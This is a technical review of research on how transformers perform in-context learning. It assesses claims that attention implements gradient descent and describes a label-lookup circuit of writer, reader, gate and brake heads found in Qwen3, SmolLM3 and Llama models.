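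Dai and colleagues also used their account to design a new kind of attention. They added a running average of past values to each attention output, by analogy with *momentum*, the running average of past gradients that optimisers often use. In a model with 350 million parameters, this raised average accuracy on six in-context learning datasets from 51.9 to 54.7 per cent. But the change also makes the model favour recent tokens, which Dai and colleagues note is already known to help language models, so the improvement is weak evidence that attention performs gradient descent.

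### Random updates and untrained models

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, rechecked the similarity scores with the 1.3-billion-parameter model and found a flaw in how Dai and colleagues had measured changes to attention outputs. Dai and colleagues had scaled each output to length one before subtracting one from another.

Scaling can make unrelated changes look similar. Let $z$ be the output without examples, and let prompting and fine-tuning add random vectors $r$ and $r'$ that are at right angles to $z$ and to each other. If both have squared length $3\lVert z\rVert^2$, the new outputs are twice as long as $z$. After scaling, the two changes are

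$$\frac{r - z}{2\lVert z\rVert} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{r' - z}{2\lVert z\rVert}.$$

Both now contain $-z$, so their cosine similarity is 1/4, although the changes had nothing in common. This is higher than either average in the table above. When Deutch and colleagues skipped the scaling, the average similarity fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

The attention-score measure compared the scores themselves, so much of the similarity could come from parts of the scores that neither prompting nor fine-tuning had changed. When Deutch and colleagues compared the changes in the scores instead, the average similarity fell from 0.435 to 0.267.

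They also introduced a much better baseline by repeating the measurements on untrained models, which cannot learn from a prompt. These are the averages over the five datasets in that comparison:

| Model | Changes to attention outputs | Changes to attention scores |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.086 | 0.220 |
| Untrained | 0.088 | 0.150 |
| Untrained, but with the trained model's embeddings and layer normalisation | 0.124 | 0.102 |

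Training made no difference to the similarity in attention outputs, so that similarity cannot be evidence of a learned ability. Deutch and colleagues conclude that untrained models show at least as much similarity as trained ones. The attention scores support this less clearly, because the trained model showed more similarity on average, though not on every dataset. Some of the similarity in attention scores could therefore reflect something the model learned.

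### Updates that use only earlier layers

Deutch and colleagues also point out a structural difference, which they call *layer causality*. When a prompted model computes layer 5, it can use only the results of layers 1 to 4, whereas ordinary fine-tuning updates layer 5 using a gradient that passes back through all the later layers.

They therefore tried a *layer-causal* version of gradient descent, which predicts the next token directly from each layer's output, measures the error and updates only that layer. This raised the similarity of attention-output changes from 0.102 to 0.167 and of attention-score changes from 0.267 to 0.336. It clearly beat the untrained models on attention scores and usually beat them slightly on attention outputs.

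The scores are still low. A cosine similarity of 0.167 means that only about 3 per cent of either change's squared length lies along the direction of the other. The layer-causal updates also had larger gradients than ordinary ones, which might explain some of the improvement. Deutch and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the result as a reason to look for a better variant.

The reanalysis is most useful for judging the construction where it distinguishes two meanings of "gradient descent" in this literature. Dai and colleagues mean gradient descent on the language model's own weights, while von Oswald and colleagues mean gradient descent on a small regression model whose predictions the Transformer computes. The small model's gradient is a simple formula that one attention layer can evaluate, so layer causality is no obstacle. The reanalysis is good evidence against the claim about the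 language model's own weights, but it doesn't test the claim about the small regression model.

### What the constructed weights would look like in LLaMA

Shen and colleagues challenge both versions. They take the claim to be that in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent for *any* pretrained Transformer and *any* well-defined task. This is much easier to refute than the claim that some models use gradient descent on some tasks. They acknowledge that their formulation may be too strong, but say it is unclear what restrictions a weaker claim should have.

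Results from regression prompts don't automatically carry over to models trained on text, so the objection about training data is correct on that point, but it doesn't show that the mechanisms differ. Later experiments by von Oswald and colleagues on next-token prediction are only a little closer to language modeling, because they used sequences from simulated dynamical systems rather than text.

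In their sparsity argument, Shen and colleagues assume that the input and the label each fill a vector as wide as LLaMA-7B's token vectors, which have 4,096 dimensions. Only 4,096 of the key matrix's 67 million entries would then be nonzero, and the value matrix would be about 75 per cent zeros. The real matrices of LLaMA and of GPT-J, another language model, are much less sparse. But given the rotation argument, we should expect this even from a model that uses the construction.

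A more serious objection concerns rank. Each attention head in LLaMA-7B compares vectors of only 128 dimensions, so its key-query product has rank at most 128. To do regression on the whole token vector, the construction would need rank 4,096, and no rotation can remove that difference. But a head could take a gradient step on a few dozen features and leave the rest of the residual stream unchanged, so the rank limit rules out only the version that uses the whole vector.

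### Learning rates and moving weights

The construction multiplies its output by $\eta/N$, where $N$ is the number of examples. Shen and colleagues ask how a model with fixed weights could apply a factor that changes with $N$, and note that the factor becomes infinite when there are no examples.

This is a real problem for the linear construction, but softmax attention avoids it by dividing by the sum of its exponentiated scores. The case of no examples is a quirk of the notation, because the factor then multiplies an empty sum.

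Shen and colleagues also tested GPT-J checkpoints from late in training, between steps 310,000 and 380,000, on four datasets with eight examples in the prompt. The weights kept changing over this period, but in-context accuracy barely changed. They infer that many different settings of the weights can produce in-context learning, so showing that one particular setting performs gradient descent is not enough to explain how trained models do it.

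Supporters of the construction can accept this, because infinitely many weight settings implement the same gradient step, and steps with slightly different learning rates or preconditioners would give similar accuracy. Shen and colleagues also averaged the weight changes over all layers, so a few heads that perform in-context learning could have stayed almost constant while the rest of the model changed. To test this, researchers would have to identify any such heads and track their key-query and output-value products across checkpoints.

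### The order of the examples

Shen and colleagues' strongest argument concerns the order of the examples, and it holds however the weights are written. Full-batch gradient descent averages the gradient over all the examples before each update, so their order can't affect the result. Language models, however, often give different answers when the same examples are reordered.

To measure the difference, they gave LLaMA-7B eight news-classification examples in ten different orders. For each token in the vocabulary, they computed the standard deviation of its output probability across the orders, and added these up. They did the same after fine-tuning with full-batch gradient descent and with two methods that can depend on order, stochastic gradient descent and Adam. Prompting was much more sensitive to order than any of the three fine-tuning methods. Qwen-7B and GPT-J showed the same pattern.

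This sensitivity to example order rules out an exact match with full-batch gradient descent. It isn't specific evidence against gradient descent, though, because it equally rules out an exact match with least squares, ridge regression or nearest neighbours, which also ignore order.

The argument also doesn't cover every sequential update, as Deutch and colleagues note. For example, a regression model might start with two weights at zero, use a learning rate of 0.5, and train on the input $(1, 0)$ with label 1 and the input $(1, 1)$ with label 3. The weights $(1, 2)$ fit both examples. One step on each example, in that order, gives $(1.75, 1.25)$, while the reverse order gives $(1.25, 1.5)$.

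If we keep cycling through the two examples, both orders approach $(1, 2)$ and the difference disappears. Shen and colleagues trained for 200 passes, measured order sensitivity every 20, and found that it shrank as training went on. Dai and colleagues fine-tuned for only one pass, when the order of the examples has far more influence. A fair test of their claim would measure order sensitivity after that single pass.

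The inner regression step can also depend on the order of the examples. Causal attention corrects each example's label using only that example and earlier ones. The errors left after one constructed layer therefore depend on the order, and after a second layer the answer can too. The proof of order-independence assumes full-batch steps, which a stack of causal layers does not perform exactly.

### Comparing the outputs

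Shen and colleagues also compared LLaMA-7B's predictions after prompting with its predictions after fine-tuning, on four datasets and with between one and eight examples. Besides accuracy, they measured how many of the ten most likely next tokens the two methods shared and how closely the probabilities of those shared tokens agreed. As a reference, they compared the predictions from prompts that contained the same examples in different orders.

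Shuffling the examples in a prompt changed the model's predictions much less than switching from prompting to fine-tuning did. Prompting was also usually more accurate than fine-tuning and improved faster with extra examples. On the news dataset, fine-tuning on eight examples gave 42 per cent accuracy, and using 512 examples raised this only to 69 per cent. The gap between prompting and fine-tuning varied little with model size, from 1.5 billion parameters to LLaMA's 7 billion.

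But low overlap doesn't show that two models learned by different methods. Shen and colleagues compared models fine-tuned by gradient descent that differed only in learning rate and number of passes, and most pairs had little overlap too.

Shen and colleagues also tried to test the inner-model version by fine-tuning only the value matrix of a single layer, because the construction stores the starting regression weights $W_0$ there. The gap remained, but the experiment differs from the construction in two ways. The constructed layer changes the label slots and never its value matrix, and its loss is the squared error of a regression, whereas the experiment minimised a next-token loss. Fine-tuning a value matrix is therefore not the step the construction describes. Shen and colleagues also say that they could not search all the possible sub-models because this would take far too much computing.

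Changing the labels is a more direct way to test what a prompted model learns from them. Dherin and colleagues cite earlier work in which replacing the labels in a prompt with random ones did not dramatically reduce performance. A learner that started from scratch and fit those labels would do very badly. The result suggests that the examples serve partly to indicate a task the model already knows, at least for common tasks like sentiment classification. A good starting model might stay accurate after a gradient step on a few random labels, but then the starting model would explain most of the accuracy.

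### Tests on newer models

In *IA2*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025) studied more recent models, Qwen3-4B and several small versions of Llama 3.2. They gave each model the same examples either through fine-tuning or in its prompt, then compared the resulting attention outputs at the positions where the model writes its answer. The outputs were more alike near the first and last layers than in the middle layers, where Mishra and colleagues expect the model to process the examples as a set.

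The two methods also differed in *calibration*, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. With four news examples, Qwen3-4B was about equally accurate after prompting (30.0 per cent) and fine-tuning (27.9 per cent). But its calibration error was 0.13 after prompting and 0.52 after fine-tuning, so the fine-tuned model was far more overconfident.

Mishra and colleagues then trained the weights to reproduce the prompted model's attention outputs without the prompt. On SST2, this gave 82.7 per cent accuracy with four examples, close to the 85.4 per cent from prompting. Ordinary fine-tuning on the labels gave 65.2 per cent. A change to the weights can therefore imitate much of what a prompt does, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't produce that change. This is fairly strong evidence against treating prompting and ordinary fine-tuning as the same process. Like the experiments by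 Shen and colleagues, whose paper shares two authors with this one, the experiment compares prompting with fine-tuning run to convergence, so it doesn't test a single gradient step.

The inner-model version does predict that an example the model already expects should have little effect, because each example in the construction contributes in proportion to its error. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, studied this with verbs that allow two word orders, as in "send Anna a letter" and "send a letter to Anna". After reading one order, a language model is more likely to use it again. The same researchers had earlier found that this effect is larger when the order is unusual for the verb, as error-driven learning would predict. A Bayesian learner would also change its expectations more after a surprise, so this finding alone doesn't single out gradient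 descent.

The 2026 experiments averaged Llama-2-13B's activations at the verb after several example sentences, then added this average to the model's activations on a new sentence presented without examples. From layer 15 of 40 onwards, this shifted the model towards the word order in the examples. But the shift was not larger for unusual combinations, so the added vector reproduced the preference for that word order but not the error-driven part of the effect.

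Zhou and colleagues also found a direction in these vectors that corresponds to the error, the difference between the word order that the verb favours and the one in the examples. Moving the vectors along this direction changed the model's preferences as an error-driven account predicts. So the vectors contain information about the error, but adding them to the model doesn't make it respond to surprise. The evidence is limited because the error measure partly just reflects which word order the examples used, and the vectors came from only one position in the sentence. A closer test of the construction would measure whether a head's contribution from an example's label shrinks when the model already predicts that label.

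Some current evidence favours other explanations, or at least doesn't favour gradient descent. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) reports that in-context learning behaves similarly both to classifiers trained by gradient descent and to nearest-neighbour classifiers, given the same examples. Because these methods are so different, the similarity can't show which of them, if either, the model uses. *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes work by Yin and Steinhardt in which larger models depended mainly on heads that carry a compact representation of the task. A rival account, that heads look up labels, has more direct support from interventions on language models.

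### Weights predicted from early training on text

None of these experiments compares a language model's weights with predicted weights, as von Oswald and colleagues did for a single layer. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, did make such a comparison for models trained on text. They calculated which weights the first steps of training should produce, given the statistics of the text, instead of choosing an algorithm and writing weights for it.

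Their model has attention layers but no MLPs. Early in training, each weight matrix should be roughly proportional to the leading term of its gradient. For the output matrix, the entry for tokens $i$ and $j$ should be proportional to

$$P(i)\,P(j\mid i) - \frac{P(i)}{|V|},$$

where $P(i)$ is how often token $i$ occurs, $P(j\mid i)$ is how often $j$ comes next and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The matrix therefore learns which words tend to follow which. The predicted value matrices combine this with a table of which words appear earlier in the same text, so they can link "fish" with "pond". The predicted key-query matrices direct attention towards tokens that help to predict the next one.

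Im and colleagues trained a three-layer model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, using a vocabulary of 3,000 words. With a small learning rate, the cosine similarity between predicted and learned weights stayed at or above 0.998 for 100 epochs. With a learning rate ten times larger, it was at least 0.9 after 30 epochs and above 0.7 after 100.

The design mostly avoids the problem that different weights can compute the same function. Each layer has a single key-query matrix and a single value matrix, so there are no factors to rescale. Each word also has its own fixed dimension in the residual stream, so rotating the model would change its inputs. A plain cosine similarity is therefore meaningful here, though it would not be in LLaMA.

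The match is good evidence about training, because Im and colleagues derived the weights from the text and the training rule instead of fitting them to the finished model. The match also held for much longer than their theorem guarantees. For three layers and sequences of 200 tokens, the stated conditions cover only about five steps at the smaller learning rate.

But the model had not learned much by the end of the run with the larger learning rate. Its loss had fallen from 8.00, equivalent to guessing uniformly among 3,000 words, to 5.35, equivalent to guessing among about 210. Some agreement is also unsurprising this early, because weights that start near zero must resemble the gradients added during training. The theory predicts the same leading terms for every layer, so at this stage it can't be used to distinguish the layers' roles.

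Im and colleagues found a similar early match in Pythia-1.4B, a standard language model with MLPs and multiple heads. The weights later drifted away from the prediction, starting with the earlier layers. Heads in the middle of the model specialised fastest. For this model they had to compare covariance matrices instead of the weights, which is a weaker test because two attention matrices can have the same covariance and still direct attention to different tokens.

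The predicted weights describe associations that the model stores during training. In the Pythia comparison, the researchers gave the model one token at a time, so it had no examples to learn from. The match is therefore not direct evidence about whether language models run gradient descent on their prompts. It does show that researchers can predict a text-trained model's weights in detail before looking at them, which nobody has yet done for the gradient step.

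## A label-lookup circuit built by hand, trained from scratch and found in language models

If a prompt labels sentences about food "foo" and praise for films "bar", a language model can learn this mapping only from the examples. In the preprint *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) traced how the base models Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B do this. They describe a lookup in which the model stores each sentence's class at its label and later retrieves the labels whose class matches the query. They also wrote weights for the same circuit by hand. Because they did this after finding the circuit, the weights show that its parts are sufficient for the lookup but are not a prediction about the three models.

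### One prompt through the circuit

One of their prompts has four examples. Sentences about an omelet and about pancakes have the label "foo", and praise for a film and for a book has the label "bar". The query is about a steak, so the right answer is "foo".

In the middle layers, about twenty *writer* heads attend from each label token back to the sentence before it and add the sentence's class to the label token's residual stream. Each label token then holds both a class and a label:

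| Label token | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class of its sentence | food | praise | praise | food |
| Label | foo | bar | bar | foo |
| Same class as the query | yes | no | no | yes |

At the arrow after the query, other heads write the query's class. About ninety *reader* heads in the upper layers compare this class with the stored classes, attend more to the first and fourth label tokens, and copy "foo". These reader heads are induction heads that match on a class instead of an identical token.

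Softmax forces a reader to put its attention somewhere, even when no position holds useful information. The readers put their spare attention on the first position in the prompt, the *attention sink*. Sixteen heads in the early layers detect whether a label has occurred before. A signal derived from this, the *gate*, reaches the query and shifts the readers' attention away from the sink. In this prompt both labels repeat, so the gate opens. The model gave the right label about 20 per cent of the time with one example per class, and 96 per cent of the time with six.

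Finally, about two dozen heads lower the score of the most recent label. Gao and Gao call them *brakes*. They offset the readers' tendency to favour examples near the end of the prompt.

### Separating the class from the label

Gao and Gao measured the *margin*, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. A margin of 1 nat means the right label is about 2.7 times as likely as the wrong one. In most experiments, they moved selected activations from one prompt to another that differed in one place.

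The first experiment swapped the two labels throughout the prompt, which reverses the right answer. In Qwen, giving eight strong readers the values from the swapped prompt lowered the margin by 2.16 nats, while giving them the keys raised it by 0.56. The second experiment replaced one example's sentence with one from the other class. Giving the readers the keys from this prompt lowered the margin by 0.55 nats, while giving them the values raised it by 0.10. A different sentence from the same class changed the margin by only 0.08 nats. So these readers use the keys to find an example by its class and the values to copy its label.

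The effects that Gao and Gao tabulate for SmolLM3 and Llama come from moving keys and values together, so the evidence for this separation is best in Qwen.

The query's class is represented differently from the stored classes. In Qwen, two heads account for 40 per cent of the effect of switching to a query from the other class, and they write in a direction almost orthogonal to the writers' direction. The readers' key-query products therefore have to map between these two directions. In the gradient-step construction, the key-query product is a multiple of the identity, so a search for that pattern would miss these readers.

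### Testing the gate, the readers and the brakes

In Qwen, a single direction in the residual stream at the query separates prompts with repeated labels from prompts without them. The average position along this direction was +18 with repeats and −21 without. Removing the sixteen repeat detectors lowered the average with repeats to about zero, while removing sixteen random heads changed it by at most 0.7. The detectors therefore account for roughly half of the separation, and the source of the other half is unknown.

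To test what the gate does, Gao and Gao added this direction to prompts without repeats. In three strong readers, the sink's attention score fell by 1.75 to 3.65 nats relative to the matching labels. A random direction of the same size changed it by at most 0.2 nats. But when they removed the gate signal from the queries of twenty readers, its effect on the margin fell by only a quarter to a third. The rest may travel through other readers, or in a form that this test can't remove.

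Removing the readers or brakes also had a larger effect than removing random heads from the same layers. Removing 20 readers lowered Qwen's margin by 0.74 nats, while removing random heads raised it by 0.02. Removing 24 brakes raised it by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for random heads. Gao and Gao chose the heads on one set of prompts and ran these tests on another.

The same parts appear in all three models, but their arrangement varies:

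| | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a class flip's effect carried by twenty readers | 60% | 105% | 45% |
| Share of the readers' effect that passes through the last six layers | about 64% | about 63% | none found |
| Heads that write the query's class | two carry 40% | spread over many | spread over many |
| Prompts without repeats that still get a label | 10% | – | 67% |

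(The first two rows are for rare-word labels.)

The gate is the least consistent part. Removing the repeat detectors moved the gate signal in the expected direction in every model, but it raised SmolLM3's margin by 0.90 nats. Gao and Gao therefore claim only for Qwen that the detectors affect the answer through the gate. In Llama, heads that scored high on a standard test for induction heads kept the readers attending to the sink, and removing these heads raised the margin by about a nat. The test is therefore a poor guide to what a head contributes here.

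Gao and Gao also tested whether the heads they had named were enough on their own. At the query position, they replaced the output of every other head with an average or with its output on another prompt. A set of 79 heads kept about 60 per cent of Qwen's margin. A larger set of 189, out of the model's 1,152, exceeded the full model's margin, partly because many of the heads left out reduce the margin. Random sets of similar size did much worse. The test covers only the reading stage, because Gao and Gao left the label tokens intact. The results also depend on the replacement values. With averages from ordinary text, the named heads did no better than random ones, which Gao and Gao attribute to activations far outside their usual range.

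### Why many heads share a role

Gao and Gao removed 288 heads from Llama one at a time. No single removal changed the margin by more than 0.12 nats, and 271 changed it by no more than 0.03. But removing the 24 highest-ranked brakes together raised the margin by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for random heads.

Gao and Gao's explanation is that individual heads have too little output. No head in Qwen adds more than 0.2 nats directly to the final scores, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. The arithmetic is right, but it explains less than Gao and Gao suggest. It takes the trained heads' small outputs as given and doesn't show why training left them so weak. It also counts only direct contributions, whereas much of the readers' effect passes through later layers. When the class flips, attention in the main reader layers directly accounts for 0.36 nats of the 1.33-nat change,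 and attention in the last six layers for 1.12. The calculation therefore explains the number of heads that write the final answer better than it explains why there are ninety readers.

Gao and Gao found that amplifying three of Qwen's strongest readers did not make up for removing the other seventeen in their set. The removal lowered the margin by 0.89 nats. Multiplying the outputs of the remaining three by four recovered only about half of that, and multiplying by eight gave a worse result. The other readers must therefore contribute something these three lack, beyond a larger total output. Why training spreads the work this way remains an open question.

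Some circuits for in-context learning are less widely spread. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) describes a three-stage circuit for copying abstract patterns. Some heads rank among the top few in their stage whether the prompt has one example or ten.

### The failed prediction for longer prompts

If a reader's scores depend only on whether an example matches, its total attention to the matching labels should be

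$$m = \frac{a\,n}{a\,n + (N - n) + c}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples and $n$ is the number that match the query's class. A matching label gets $a$ times as much attention as one that doesn't match, and $c$ is the combined weight of the sink and all other tokens on the same scale. Gao and Gao fitted the constants for each head on prompts with 12 examples. The formula came within 0.1 of the measured attention for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama. It also worked fairly well on prompts with one example per class, with median errors of 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama.

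They then used the formula to predict attention on prompts with 18 examples and set a median error below 0.07 as the criterion for success. The median error was 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in Llama, and the formula overestimated attention for more than 90 per cent of the heads.

With $a = 4$ and $c = 30$, the formula puts $24/60 = 0.40$ of the attention on matching labels when 6 of 12 examples match, and $36/75 = 0.48$ when 9 of 18 match. But in trained heads the total hardly rises. One strong reader in Qwen put 0.18 of its attention on six matching labels and 0.19 on nine, so each label received less.

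Part of the error may come from keeping $c$ fixed, since a longer prompt also contains more ordinary tokens. If $c$ also grew by half in this example, the total would return to 0.40. But growth in $c$ can't explain why Qwen's sharpest readers gave the sink about 35 per cent of their attention at both lengths. If the sink's score stayed the same and everything else grew by half, its share would fall to about 26 per cent. Gao and Gao say they can describe this pattern but not yet explain it.

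### The hand-built network

The hand-built network has three attention layers and no MLPs. Its residual stream has separate blocks for quantities such as the class, the label and the gate.

- In layer 1, writers copy each sentence's class to its label token and the query's class to the final arrow. A detector marks repeated labels.
- In layer 2, one head averages these marks and writes the result into the gate block at the arrow.
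- In layer 3, the readers' queries combine the query's class with the gate. Their keys are the stored classes and a fixed key for the sink, and their values are the labels.

Gao and Gao then repeated several of the interventions from Qwen:

| Prompt | Change to the network | Attention on the sink | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repeated labels | none | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| No repeated labels | add the gate signal | near 0 | 0.73 |
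| Repeated labels | none | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| Repeated labels | remove the detector | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Repeated labels | remove the detector, add the gate signal | – | 0.84 |
| Repeated labels | as above, but hide the signal from the readers | – | 0.39 |

The middle steps resemble Qwen, where removing the detectors lowered the margin by 0.28 nats on prompts with repeated labels and adding the gate signal brought it back to within 0.04 of normal. The result in the last row is too clean to expect in a trained model, because the hand-built gate can act only through the readers' queries. Removing the writers also reduced the hand-built network's margin to zero, but in Qwen, removing six named writers did no more damage than removing six random heads.

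The hand-built network also matches the attention formula exactly, but this isn't evidence for the formula, which is just the softmax written out for these scores. The network's task is easier than a language model's, because the classes already have their own block, so it doesn't have to extract them from English sentences.

### When training produces the gate

A better test is whether the parts appear in networks that learned their weights through training. Gao and Gao trained four-layer Transformers with 3.4 million parameters on an artificial version of the task. Each "sentence" was three words that shared exactly one hidden class, and every prompt used newly drawn labels.

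They first trained three networks on a mixture of prompts with and without repeated labels, and three only on prompts with repeated labels. All six learned the task. Swapping the residual stream at a label token in the layers that do the writing changed the margin by 7 to 11 nats, and one or two heads in the last layer did the reading. This supports the writing and reading roles, but the test is less specific than the one in Qwen because swapping the whole residual stream moves the class and the label together.

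None of the six networks had a gate. No direction at the query reliably separated prompts with repeated labels from prompts without them, and the networks were equally accurate on both. After seeing this result, Gao and Gao suggested that a gate did not form because looking up the label was always correct in this training data, so suppressing the lookup would never have helped.

They tested this explanation by changing the training data so that prompts without repeats had an unpredictable answer that never appeared among the examples. Looking up a label was therefore always wrong on those prompts. Four of five networks learned the task, and all four developed a signal that distinguished the two kinds of prompt. Their margins were about 9 nats with repeats and 2 without. Training rewarded this difference, so interventions on the signal are better evidence of a gate. Moving the activations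 along the signal's direction worked clearly better than a random push in three of the four networks, but it both opened and closed the gate in only one.

The experiment shows that penalising unnecessary lookups can produce a gate. Language models may have a gate for the same reason, but that depends on their training text, which the experiment doesn't examine.

### Label tokens in earlier work

Researchers already knew that label tokens matter. In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) stopped label words in GPT2-XL and GPT-J from attending to earlier text. This changed the models' predictions substantially when done in the first five layers, but had little effect when done in the last five or to random other words. In deeper layers, attention to each label word predicted the model's answer well.

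Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, proposed much the same sequence of encoding, merging and retrieval. In Llama 3 8B, stopping label tokens from attending to the token that summarises their sentence lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. Stopping the query from attending to the labels lowered it by 10.2 points. Blocking the same number of attention connections at random lowered it by less than 0.2 points. But removing the examples altogether lowered it by 17.9 points, so some of their information must reach the answer by other routes.

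Those tests used ordinary classification tasks, whose labels are meaningful words. Gao and Gao studied such labels by running each prompt twice, once with labels like "animal" and "food" matched to their meanings and once with the two swapped. Qwen's margin was 5.40 nats with the matched labels and 0.35 with the swapped ones. Half the sum of these margins, 2.87, measures the effect of the examples, and half the difference, 2.52, measures the effect of the words' meanings. The effect of meaning arises mostly outside the lookup circuit. In the Qwen3 family, its size relative to the effect of the examples fell from 1.03 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.73 at 8 billion, although the smallest model already had readers, brakes and a gate.

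### Function vectors and roles that transfer

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found heads whose outputs represent the task itself, such as "give the antonym". They averaged each head's output over many prompts for a task, then inserted that average into prompts with shuffled labels and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. The *function vector* is the sum of the average outputs of the heads with the largest effect, ten in GPT-J.

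Adding this vector to GPT-J raised its average accuracy across six tasks from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent on prompts with no examples, so the vector works in a context very different from the one it came from. The heads attend mainly to the examples' labels, as Gao and Gao's readers do. But Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, treat induction heads and function-vector heads as distinct, though correlated, mechanisms.

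Gao and Gao compare function vectors to the code that Qwen's two query heads write. The comparison seems loose, because a function vector represents the task and stays the same for every query, while the query code represents the current sentence's class.

Another useful test of a head's role is how well its output works in a different prompt. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) studied heads in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The heads met three common standards: removing them hurt performance on the task, a probe could read task information from them, and restoring their output repaired the damage. Quirke then moved their activations into prompts that required a different computation.

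In one case, he moved an early head's output from a time-addition prompt to a matching time-subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21 nats, but an activation from another time-subtraction prompt raised it by 1.34, so the head had carried something less specific than "addition". No head he tested transferred its computation cleanly. This doesn't show that transferable roles are absent, because the full test covered only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, and his checks confirmed that the method could detect such a transfer only in more limited settings.

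Gao and Gao's evidence goes beyond removal and probing, because they move activations between prompts and use matched controls. But most of their prompt pairs differ in only one place, so these tests don't show that a role stays the same when the context changes more. One experiment comes closer to showing this. It uses features such as parity, which the models never learned to sort words by, apparently because they don't represent those features in a readable form. When Gao and Gao wrote the class direction into the right label tokens and the query by hand, accuracy on such prompts rose from 50 to 71 per cent. They supplied the classification themselves, but the rest of the circuit could use it on a task where the circuit normally fails.

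### Lookup or gradient descent

Gao and Gao say they found no step that resembles fitting a rule or taking a gradient step. But a lookup differs less from a single gradient step than this suggests, because both can give the same answer. In the steak prompt, we can code food and "foo" as +1, and praise and "bar" as −1. A gradient step from zero multiplies each example's label by its stored class and the query class, then adds up the products. All four products are +1, so the answer is "foo". A lookup that reads only the two food examples also answers "foo".

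The praise examples support "foo" in the gradient step but contribute nothing to a perfect lookup. Qwen's typical readers fall between these two methods. They favour a matching label by only 0.2 to 0.4 nats, a factor of about 1.2 to 1.5, so they also attend to many labels of the wrong class. In this respect they are more like the nearly linear softmax heads in He and colleagues' regression networks than a sharp induction head. The mechanism is a lookup by class, but this doesn't rule out describing it as one gradient step on class features.

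Repeated gradient steps are easier to distinguish because each step would replace the labels with the remaining errors, so changing one example's sentence would change the values stored at label tokens as well as the keys. In Qwen, moving the values of eight strong readers in that experiment changed the margin by only 0.10 nats, in the opposite direction to the full effect. This is some evidence against repeated steps, though Gao and Gao didn't design the experiment to test for them. They could test for repeated steps by checking whether a label's stored value shrinks when earlier examples already predict that label.

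Cho and colleagues reject gradient descent as an explanation of in-context learning for another reason: wrong labels harm gradient descent more. But Gao and Gao's results with meaningful labels suggest that much of in-context learning's robustness to wrong labels could come from what the label words mean.

The finding also covers a narrow kind of task. The main experiments used two classes, short sentences and at most 12 examples, and the lookup worked only for classes that the model already represented. Copying the label of a matching class can't solve a regression prompt whose answer is a new number, so we can't infer from these experiments what a language model does with one.
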